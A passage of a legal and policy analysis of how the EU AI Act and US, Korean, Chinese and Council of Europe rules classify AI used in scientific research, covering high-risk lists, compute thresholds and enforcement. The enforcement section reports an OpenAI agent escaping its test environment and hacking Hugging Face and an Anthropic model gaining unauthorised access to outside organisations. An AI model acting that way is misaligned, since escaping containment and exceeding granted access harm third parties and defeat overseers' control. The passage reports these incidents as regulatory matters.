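The European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly. Software that scores or ranks material, or labels it as more or less useful, does more than a procedural task. The Commission also assesses linked parts together, so a provider cannot split a hiring tool into harmless-looking parts to avoid the high-risk classification. Paragraphs 75 and 90 of the draft do not quite match on agents. Under paragraph 75, an agent's linked steps count as one high-risk system if together they serve a listed purpose. Read literally, paragraph 90 rules out the derogation for any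 part of an agentic system. Paragraph 75 is the more sensible rule, because an agent that only files application forms is no more dangerous for doing so in several steps.

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the derogation. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, behaviour or performance at work. Ranking job applicants is clearly profiling, but studies of other people's decisions are harder to classify. The Commission exempts a tool that flags when an instructor's marking departs from its usual pattern, but not one that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions and also evaluates the interviewers' personal characteristics. The distinction is between evaluating decisions and evaluating the people who made them, and in practice the first can become the second. A researcher who audits hiring for bias is safer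 using anonymised records, which the Commission accepts in another example.

### Systems sold for any purpose

The lists work when a provider has said what its system is for. Paragraph 12 of the draft covers systems that a provider's instructions, contracts, marketing or technical documents describe as suitable for almost any task without consistently excluding high-risk uses. The European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk, particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the provider's advertising promotes it. The provider must describe the limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

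Paragraph 12 is still a draft. The consultation was due to end on 23 July 2026, a month later than first planned, according to the European Commission's public summary page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, found no formal timetable. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so providers still have only the May wording to work from.

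Suppose a company sells a science assistant and advertises it for any research task, from reading papers to analysing data. Its documents do not mention hiring or grading, even to exclude them. The assistant can do both, and some university staff will ask it to. Under paragraph 12 it is high-risk, and the company would have to meet all the high-risk duties even if every customer used it only for research.

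There are good reasons for this result. The Act's definition of intended purpose refers to sales materials, so a broad promise in them is evidence of a broad purpose. A company that profits from that promise should not be able to avoid responsibility for the foreseeable uses it covers. The company is far better placed than a university department to test whether its system ranks people fairly. It can also avoid the high-risk tier fairly easily by naming the uses it excludes and keeping its advertising consistent with those exclusions.

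DLA Piper objected to paragraph 12 while the consultation was still open. Its briefing of 18 June, *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), described the paragraph as in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warned that it "may set a high bar". The firm pointed out that many providers advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public administration, and could not avoid the presumption by adding a clause to their terms. The objection is weak for companies that advertise recruitment uses, since the rule ought to catch them. It is stronger for the science assistant, whose maker has merely said nothing about recruitment.

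The text of the Act supports the maker. Under Article 3(12) the provider has to specify the use, including its particular context and conditions, and a provider that doesn't mention a use hasn't specified it. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for some uses outside the intended purpose, yet paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to decide what the intended purpose includes. Article 25(1)(c) is also a problem for the Commission because it covers people who turn a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, which assumes that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk to begin with. The Commission could answer that the article still applies where the original provider has properly excluded high-risk uses. That answer works for Article 25, but it does not explain how a provider can specify a use by failing to mention it.

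The rule has a more basic weakness for science, because it is unrelated to scientific danger. The assistant becomes high-risk because it could sort CVs, while its ability to explain how to stabilise a toxin has no effect on its tier. If the company rules out hiring, grading and the other listed uses in all its documents, the assistant leaves the high-risk tier even though it can still give the same explanation. Paragraph 12 is reasonable for office assistants, which people do use to screen applicants, but for scientific assistants it mostly rewards careful drafting. The Commission could improve it by treating silence about the listed uses more leniently when a provider markets a system for one specialised field.

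### When the laboratory becomes the provider

When a provider clearly excludes high-risk uses, responsibility for them shifts to the customer. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of a released system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The rule expressly includes general-purpose systems, and a laboratory can trigger it without writing any code. Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, also takes on these duties.

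The duties are heavy for a university department, which would need a risk-management process, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software it did not build. Article 25(2) obliges the original provider to help with information and technical access, unless it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A department that ignores such an exclusion may have to produce documentation without any right to the information it needs from the provider.

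The Act sets no minimum amount of use that counts as a change of purpose, and the threshold is unsettled. A professor who once pastes five CVs into a chatbot has probably not changed its purpose. A department that writes a standing prompt, connects the chatbot to its applications portal and tells staff to rely on the scores has almost certainly done so. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

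DLA Piper argues that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose, and so may become the provider by choosing a high-risk use. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which leaves that definition to the provider, or with paragraph 12. If the vendor's intended purpose already includes hiring, a department that uses the system to rank applicants does not change that purpose. It remains a deployer, with the lighter duties of following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system. The draft thus gives universities a perverse incentive to prefer vendors that exclude no uses.

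### Changing the lists

The Commission must review Annex III every year and can amend it by delegated act, a procedure for changing parts of a law without passing a new one. Under Article 7(1), it can add a use only if the use falls in one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk if doing so does not lower the overall level of protection. It can also add to or change the conditions for the Article 6(3) derogation.

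Pathogen design and automated chemistry would not fit any of the eight areas, so the Commission could not add an entry for either by this procedure. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to create a new area. They can also extend the coverage of Annex I by widening a product law already listed there or adding another.

### Worked classifications

The table assumes that no research exemption applies and that the provider has specified the use in question.

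| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The microbiology group's agent ranks enzymes | No | Annex III has no entry for biology |
| The same agent ranks applicants for a research post | Yes | Recruitment is listed, and ranking people is profiling |
| A program files applicants' CVs in a searchable database | No, under Article 6(3) | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| A program marks laboratory reports that count towards a degree | Yes | Evaluating learning outcomes is listed |
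| Software infers patients' disease stage from their gait | Yes | It infers health data from biometric data |
| A camera system stops a laboratory robot when somebody comes near | Yes, if the machinery needs an independent check | It is a safety component |
| A chatbot helps to plan a virology experiment | No | No entry covers it, however dangerous the experiment |

The first two rows describe the same software, an agent the group built to read documents, compare them with a set of criteria and return a ranked list. When the group advertises a postdoctoral post and receives many applications, somebody gives the agent the CVs and the job description. The agent needs no new code, and its ranking looks much like the one for enzymes. But because hiring is not science, the group cannot claim the research exemption for this use, which is high-risk.

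Who is responsible depends on how the agent was created. If connecting the model to databases and tools made a new system, the group was already its provider and has now given it a high-risk purpose. With a vendor's product, the group becomes the provider if the vendor's documents properly exclude recruitment, and remains a deployer if they exclude nothing and paragraph 12 is kept.

These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, but data protection and employment law already do. The easiest course is for the group to read the CVs itself and use the agent only to file them. If the group wants the CVs ranked, it should buy a recruitment tool whose provider has accepted the high-risk duties.

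## Classifying the model by computing power and capability

Because the high-risk list leaves out biology and chemistry, the AI Act deals with dangerous scientific answers mainly by regulating the models that produce them. Its rules for general-purpose models apply once a provider releases a model in the EU, however customers use it. The provider of a very capable model must also assess what harm people could do with it.

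The EU decides which duties apply to which models mostly by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) used to train a model. The table shows how the three thresholds apply to the open-weight model that the microbiology group fine-tuned.

| Threshold | What follows | The group's case |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ operations, in a model that generates language, or images or video from text | The model is probably general-purpose | 3×10²⁴, or 30 times the threshold |
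| A modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute | The modifier becomes a provider | 2×10²¹ against 10²⁴, or 500 times too little |
| More than 10²⁵ operations | The Act presumes a systemic-risk model | 3×10²⁴, or less than a third of the threshold |

### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but gives no way to measure either. The first threshold fills that gap and comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. Developers typically use about 10²³ operations to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission added the condition about language because a model that produces language can also use it to communicate,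 store knowledge and reason. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The threshold is only indicative. A model above it is excluded if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a smaller model counts if it is unusually versatile. The Commission gives examples of excluded models that use 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, such as one that only transcribes speech and one that only plays chess. The example closest to science is a model trained specifically on weather patterns or physical systems, which generates no language and performs one kind of task.

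By the same reasoning, a model trained only on protein or DNA sequences would fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model. The European Commission counts computer code as text but does not mention biological sequences. A protein sequence also consists of letters, but a model that can write nothing else cannot discuss or plan an experiment. Because the definition is based on generality, the provider of a specialised model able to design a new toxin could owe none of the duties that apply to the provider of a chatbot with modest abilities.

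The Commission's April 2025 proposal set the threshold at 10²², and the final guidelines raised it tenfold, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission explained in a footnote that several of its earlier examples were models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, and that these did not represent what the Act should cover. The change probably spared more university laboratories than the research exemption will spare.

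### When fine-tuning makes somebody a provider

The microbiology group did not train its model from scratch, so it is responsible for the model only if it changed the model enough. The European Commission treats a modifier as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission considers a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute to be an indication of such a change.

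The threshold is one third of 3×10²⁴, or 10²⁴, and the group used 2×10²¹, which is 500 times less. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so reaching the threshold on the same model would take about a third as much data as the original developer used. No laboratory needs that much to adapt a model to one family of proteins. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the threshold now and expects more to do so as people use more compute for them.

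If the developer has not published the original model's training compute and the group cannot estimate it, the group compares its own figure with a third of 10²³, about 3.3×10²², or with a third of 10²⁵ if it started from a systemic-risk model. The group's figure would still be about 17 times below the lower of these limits. It would have been much closer to the limit in the April 2025 proposal. As Bird & Bird explain, that version set one fixed limit for every model, at a third of the threshold for general-purpose models. That threshold was then 10²², so the limit was 3.3×10²¹, and the group would have used 60% of it.

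This result weakens the group's best claim to the research exemption, which was that the fine-tuned version is a new model developed specifically for its own science. Whether the group is a provider and whether it developed a new model are separate legal questions, but it would be awkward to argue that the changes were too small to make the group a provider and large enough to make the model new.

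The one-third rule measures the effort put into a modification, which can be a poor guide to its effect. Fine-tuning on a small set of laboratory protocols for making toxins could change what a model can do in biology far more than fine-tuning on a large set of court judgments. The European Commission's underlying test, whether a modification significantly changes the model's capabilities or risk, could cover that case. The Commission's *General FAQ* omits this test and describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on hazardous material should follow the guidelines rather than the FAQ.

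A group that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes and new training data. If it had started from a systemic-risk model, it would also take on the top tier's duties.

### The systemic-risk tier

Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the top tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass this threshold, which can be before training starts because developers plan their computing in advance.

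A provider can ask the European Commission to take its model out of the tier, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because the Commission considers that a model still poses a risk after its provider has reduced it. The better argument is that the model is no longer among the most advanced, since the Commission expects that standard to rise as models improve.

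A rising standard works badly for biology, because a model's instructions for making a pathogen don't become safer when a newer model gives better ones. A model trained today with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations may be well behind the leaders, and its provider could leave the tier for that reason.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the size of the model and its data set, its number of users and its results in capability tests. A modest general-purpose model with exceptional skill in virology could enter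 the tier only by designation, but it is unclear whether exceptional skill in one subject would count as equivalent to the all-round ability of a leading model.

Article 53 sets documentation and copyright duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The documentation is for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model, which need to know its abilities and limits. Providers that release a model free of charge under a genuinely open licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless it is a systemic-risk model.

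Article 55 sets out the extra duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must test their models using standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must address risks from the model's development, release and use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

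The commercial model that the microbiology group first used is probably in the top tier, so its seller must assess what a malicious biologist could do with it. The group later chose an open-weight model that suited its proteins better. That model is outside the top tier and its protections, so its developer has only the Article 53 duties, and perhaps not all of those.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not list the risks that a provider must assess, but the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Independent experts finished drafting this voluntary code in July 2025. The chapter applies only to systemic-risk models and names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks that their model may pose.

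Scientific capability falls under the first risk. A signatory has to judge whether its model makes it significantly easier for a malicious person to develop, obtain or use such a weapon, or significantly increases the harm the weapon could do. The signatory collects outside evidence, tests the model, works through how an attack might happen, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. One important source of evidence is studies of uplift, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than with their other tools. The signatory also defines in advance the levels of risk it will accept, and reports its reasoning to the AI Office before release.

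The Code does not treat scientific skill as a risk in itself, but the skill is hard to separate from the risk. A model that can work out why a virus culture failed helps a vaccine laboratory and an attacker in much the same way.

Readers who rely on short summaries of these duties may miss the weapons entry. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gave the Commission's list of risks for the most advanced models as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, with no mention of weapons.

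The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 of the Code also requires a company to decide who oversees each systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the arrangements are sound.

By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Companies that do not sign have the same duties but must show by other means that they comply, and the Commission has warned that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

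Signing does not prove compliance either. European Parliament Research notes that only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of conformity and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

### Is computing power a good guide to scientific capability?

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and critics say the proxy is getting worse. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the thresholds ignore the computing used to run a model. A capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. Scientific work is well suited to using more computing at run time in place of more training. For example, none of the computing that Anthropic's agents used to find ART counts towards a threshold.

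Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem. Under the European Commission's counting rules, a developer counts the operations that generate private training data but not those that trained the larger model. A developer can therefore report a low figure for a distilled model that has gained much of the larger model's ability. The figure is also the developer's own estimate, with a permitted error of 30%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check these reports.

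A further difficulty, specific to science, is that training compute does not depend on what the data are about. Two models can have identical training compute even if one developer removed virology papers from the data and the other added more.

Defenders of compute thresholds emphasise timing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that regulating capabilities directly would be better in principle, but that governments often learn what a model can do only after its training or release. It adds that a threshold limits the burden to the few companies able to carry out the largest training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that compute is objective and that regulators can act on it early. The Commission can also adjust the EU threshold by delegated act. Neither paper treats compute itself as a measure of danger, and the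 second recommends capability tests alongside it.

These replies are convincing about which developers should have to test their models first, but much less convincing as a reason to let everyone else skip the tests. In practice, the developer of a model trained with 3×10²⁴ operations can skip them unless the Commission designates the model. A short set of biology tests for every general-purpose model above some lower threshold would be far less burdensome than the full Article 55 duties and would address most of the problem.

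An internal Commission note from early 2026 made a review of the threshold one of the year's priorities and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This looks like the wrong order for scientific risk, because the criteria could bring biology into the assessment of a smaller model. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The threshold had not changed by September. Raising it would save the AI Office from supervising many ordinary models, but it would also exempt some that can already give useful help in a laboratory.

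### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models itself, order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An implementing act in force since 10 August sets out how evaluations and fining proceedings work, and the Future of Life Institute reproduces it in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

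The unit that evaluates models is small, with 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, put the number of AI Office staff working on safety at 40.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

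Two incidents from the summer then dominated the agenda. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

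Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *AI must remain under human direction*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies. Five days earlier the Scientific Panel had held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on whether people can still monitor what advanced models do.

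Constantin mentions lawyers who object that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. They presumably mean the pre-market exemption in Article 2(8). An escape during a test does not obviously end that exemption, because its exception for real-world testing concerns planned trials.

The Commission's best answer is in its guidelines, which treat a model as a single model from the start of its main training run through release and any later development by the same provider. The duties to manage risk and protect the model apply throughout. The Commission's case is strong if the escaped agent ran on a model that the company had already released, or on a further-trained version of one. It is weaker for a newly trained model that no customer has used, because the duties for models depend on the model being placed on the market. Recitals 114 and 115, on which the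 lifecycle reading relies, cannot change that. The same doubt applies to models that companies keep for internal use.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk describes an open letter from campaigners, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urging the EU to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to check what providers declare about compute and test results. The Commission does not appear to have fined a provider or recalled a model by early December 2026.

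## How laws outside the European Union treat research

A laboratory with partners outside the EU has to classify the same work again under other laws, and the classification may differ. South Korea and Colorado sort AI mainly by use, as the AI Act's high-risk list does. California and New York focus on the most powerful models. China regulates services offered to the public. Some of these laws have no research exemption, but this matters less because they place most duties on the companies that supply the models.

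### Sorting by use in South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to businesses that develop or provide AI and can apply to companies abroad, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the law into three tracks, which include transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI and safety requirements for frontier models.

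High-impact AI is South Korea's counterpart to the EU's high-risk category. In CSET's English translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, the last high-impact area listed is the assessment of pupils in nurseries and schools. That entry does not mention universities, so software that marks degree examinations, which is high-risk in the EU, may not be high-impact in South Korea.

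Korea's list ends with an open category that lets the government add, by presidential decree, other areas with a significant impact on life, physical safety and basic rights. The government could plausibly use it to add pathogen design without going back to parliament, which the European Commission cannot do with its own list.

That flexibility makes the law harder to predict. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* argues that the definition of high-impact AI was still unclear after the science ministry published its first draft decree in September 2025, because the draft let the ministry decide which systems qualify.

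The Korean Act has no general exemption for research. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, an amendment promulgated two days before the Act took effect created a legal basis for AI research institutes. That legal basis does not release them from the Act's duties. Scientists instead rely on the Act's focus on businesses to stay outside its scope. A biologist who only uses a model is probably not a business operator, but it is less clear whether a university that offers its own AI tool to outsiders is one.

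Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 with an EU-style tier of high-risk systems, then replaced it before it took effect. The new statute covers automated technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" (National Law Review, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

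Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a decision as consequential if it affects a person's access to education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, or essential government services, or the price or terms of that access. The bill covers a technology only if it processes personal data and produces output that someone uses to make a decision about an individual. Software that designs proteins does neither, so the bill does not cover it.

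Colorado's research clause says a person is not a developer if they develop and use the technology "solely for research purposes" and it is "not used in a consequential decision in the research". The clause adds very little, because technology that influences no consequential decision is rarely covered anyway. The second condition is more useful as a warning, since an economist who lets an algorithm choose which applicants get places on a real training course, in order to study the results, cannot claim the exemption.

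A separate clause exempts drug and device manufacturers from most of the statute's duties for research that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees, including clinical trials of unapproved drugs.

Colorado is also more lenient than the Commission's draft guidelines towards suppliers that don't mention hiring or grading. In Colorado, a developer must give its customers documents only if the technology was marketed, configured or licensed for consequential decisions. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines would make a general science assistant high-risk if its maker didn't mention hiring or grading, but the maker would not have to provide those documents in Colorado.

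### Sorting by computing power in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026.

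Both laws apply to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A foundation model is close to what the EU calls a general-purpose model, so both laws also leave out a model trained only on protein sequences, however large it is.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three kinds of model behavior, one of which is providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition excludes information publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It could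 therefore cover a new method that a model works out for itself, but not a textbook account of a toxin.

The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from their internal use of their models. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must publish a shorter report when they release a model and must report serious incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, and New York gives them 72 hours.

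California requires the largest companies to report the risks they have found in their frontier models, even models they keep for their own research. EU law leaves it unclear whether developers must do the same for models they use only internally.

SB 53 has no exemption for universities (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). In principle, a university that trained a model above the threshold could count as a large developer, because many big universities have revenues over $500 million.

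The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state from the Act to the extent that they engage in "academic research regarding artificial intelligence models". It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to the state's research institutions.

The word "regarding" could exclude some scientific work from the exemption. A computer scientist who studies how a model deceives its users is clearly doing research regarding AI models, but a biology department that trains a very large model to find enzymes is arguably doing research regarding enzymes, so it might not qualify for the exemption if it needed it. However, no biology department is likely to train a model with 10²⁶ operations soon.

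Scientists who use somebody else's model do not need an exemption. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies which only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A laboratory that fine-tunes a very large model with a little extra training should also fall outside both laws. The laws count the original training run as well as later modifications, but they define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of computing power.

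California's legislators recognised that a high threshold could leave out models that later become dangerous. Their findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

More states are adopting frontier AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third to have one. Congress could displace at least some of these laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, but the bill does not appear to have become law by early December. An American laboratory planning a five-year project cannot assume that today's state rules will last.

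### China's measures and the Council of Europe's convention

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, sound or other content. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service. The exclusion does not depend on a scientific purpose, so it also covers a company preparing a commercial product. A supplier that sells a science model only to other businesses is arguably outside the Measures too.

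The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Article 3 excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception is broader than the AI Act's rule on real-world testing, since a laboratory experiment could also interfere with human rights.

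The Council of Europe's AI convention binds the states and organisations that ratify it, so it would affect a laboratory only through domestic law. It does not appear to be in force yet. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, and the convention had 21 signatories a month later, according to the notice of Albania's signature (2026).

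### The laws side by side

| Law | Status | What it singles out | Research clause | A general-purpose model used for science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | High-impact areas, generative AI and frontier models | None | Between: the supplier has duties, while a laboratory that only uses the model probably has none |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Automated decisions about people in seven domains | "solely for research purposes", with no consequential decision | Outside, until it influences such a decision |
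| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Foundation models above 10²⁶ operations | None | Between: the developer is inside if the model passes the threshold, and the scientist is outside |
| New York, RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | The same models | "academic research regarding artificial intelligence models", at universities in the state | Between, as in California |
| China, generative AI measures | In force since 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public | Excludes development and use without a public service | Between: a public service is inside, and work within a laboratory is outside |
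| Council of Europe convention | Apparently not yet in force | AI activities that may affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Excludes systems "not yet made available for use" | Inside once available, but the duties fall on states |

### Three ways to exempt research

Colorado exempts research based on its purpose, as the EU does in Article 2(6), while New York exempts the institution doing the research. China and the Council of Europe regulate AI only after release, except that the Council's convention also covers risky testing before release. California and South Korea have no research clause and instead limit who has duties under the law.

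An exemption based on purpose depends on a description that researchers give before they know where the work will lead. Colorado deals with part of this problem better than the EU because its exemption also depends on how people use the system. If a research tool starts to rank tenants, the exemption ends, and nobody has to prove what its developers intended. But the only later use that counts is a decision about a person, so a hazardous enzyme would not end the exemption.

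Exempting universities is much easier to administer than exempting work whose sole purpose is research, because anyone can look up a college's accreditation, while a sole purpose is hard to prove. Universities also tend to have ethics and biosafety committees, and hardly any could afford to train a model above New York's threshold, so the public currently loses little protection through the exemption. Its weakness is that people and ideas leave universities. A postdoc may take a model to a start-up, where the exemption no longer applies but the danger is the same. An independent research institute with equally careful committees gets no exemption because it awards no degrees. New York's "to the extent" wording at least stops a university from sheltering a commercial AI business.

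If a law applies only once a model is released, nobody has to predict a use or judge an institution. This works well for harms that start with customers, such as a chatbot that misleads the public. It misses harm during development, like the OpenAI agent that escaped from its test environment in the summer. It also comes late for open weights, because the law starts to apply just as the developer loses control of the copies. Nor does it cover a group that publishes a dangerous protein sequence without releasing the model that generated it.

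California and New York partly correct for this by covering internal use. Their release rules make a small allowance for research, because a developer does not "deploy" a model by giving it to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. This clearly covers a biosecurity team testing an unreleased model, but it may not cover a microbiologist who uses the same early access to look for enzymes, even if the developer calls the arrangement a pilot study.

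### The microbiology group in Colorado and New York

Suppose the group takes on two partners, sharing its agent with a research institute in Denver and its fine-tuned model with a university in New York.

In Denver, Colorado's statute does not cover ranking enzymes, because the agent processes no personal data. If the institute uses the same agent to rank applicants for a joint postdoctoral post, the research clause does not exempt it, because hiring is a consequential decision. From 1 January 2027, eleven months before the EU's high-risk rules apply to recruitment, the institute must tell applicants that it uses the technology. It must send each rejected applicant a plain account of the agent's role within 30 days. On request, it must also explain how to correct wrong data and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

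The institute may also become the developer if it deliberately reconfigures the agent for hiring. The group in Europe should have no obligations if it supplied the agent only for work on enzymes. As in the EU, the institute can avoid most of these obligations by using the agent only to file the CVs.

New York's RAISE Act does not cover the fine-tuned model, because its training compute is about a thirty-third of the threshold, even with the group's fine-tuning included. The university can therefore study the model, retrain it or give it away without relying on its own exemption. The commercial model that the group used first may well be above the threshold, in which case its developer has to publish an assessment of whether the model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon.

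New York's reporting system does not cover the result that worries a member of the group either. The state must set up a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, but the Act limits those to events such as actual harm from a catastrophic risk, injury after a theft of model weights, or a frontier model deceiving its developer. In this case, nobody has been hurt and the agent only returned a list of enzymes.

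## Medicines: where research ends and regulated evidence begins

The drug company that receives the microbiology group's enzymes has to follow medicines law as well as the AI Act. Drug development begins as open research and ends with a file of evidence for regulators, and an AI output from the early research can end up in that file. A company looks for a target, the molecule that a drug should act on. It then designs candidates, tests the best ones in cells and animals, runs trials in people, manufactures the medicine and watches for side effects. Industry and regulators have argued at length about the stage at which rules for AI should start to apply.

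### The industry's claim

The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations, or EFPIA, set out its position as the EU was finalising the AI Act. It made five points:

1. The research exemption covers AI that companies use only for research and development (R&D) of medicines.
2. Even without the exemption, most of this AI cannot be high-risk, because it is neither a regulated product under Annex I nor on the Annex III list.
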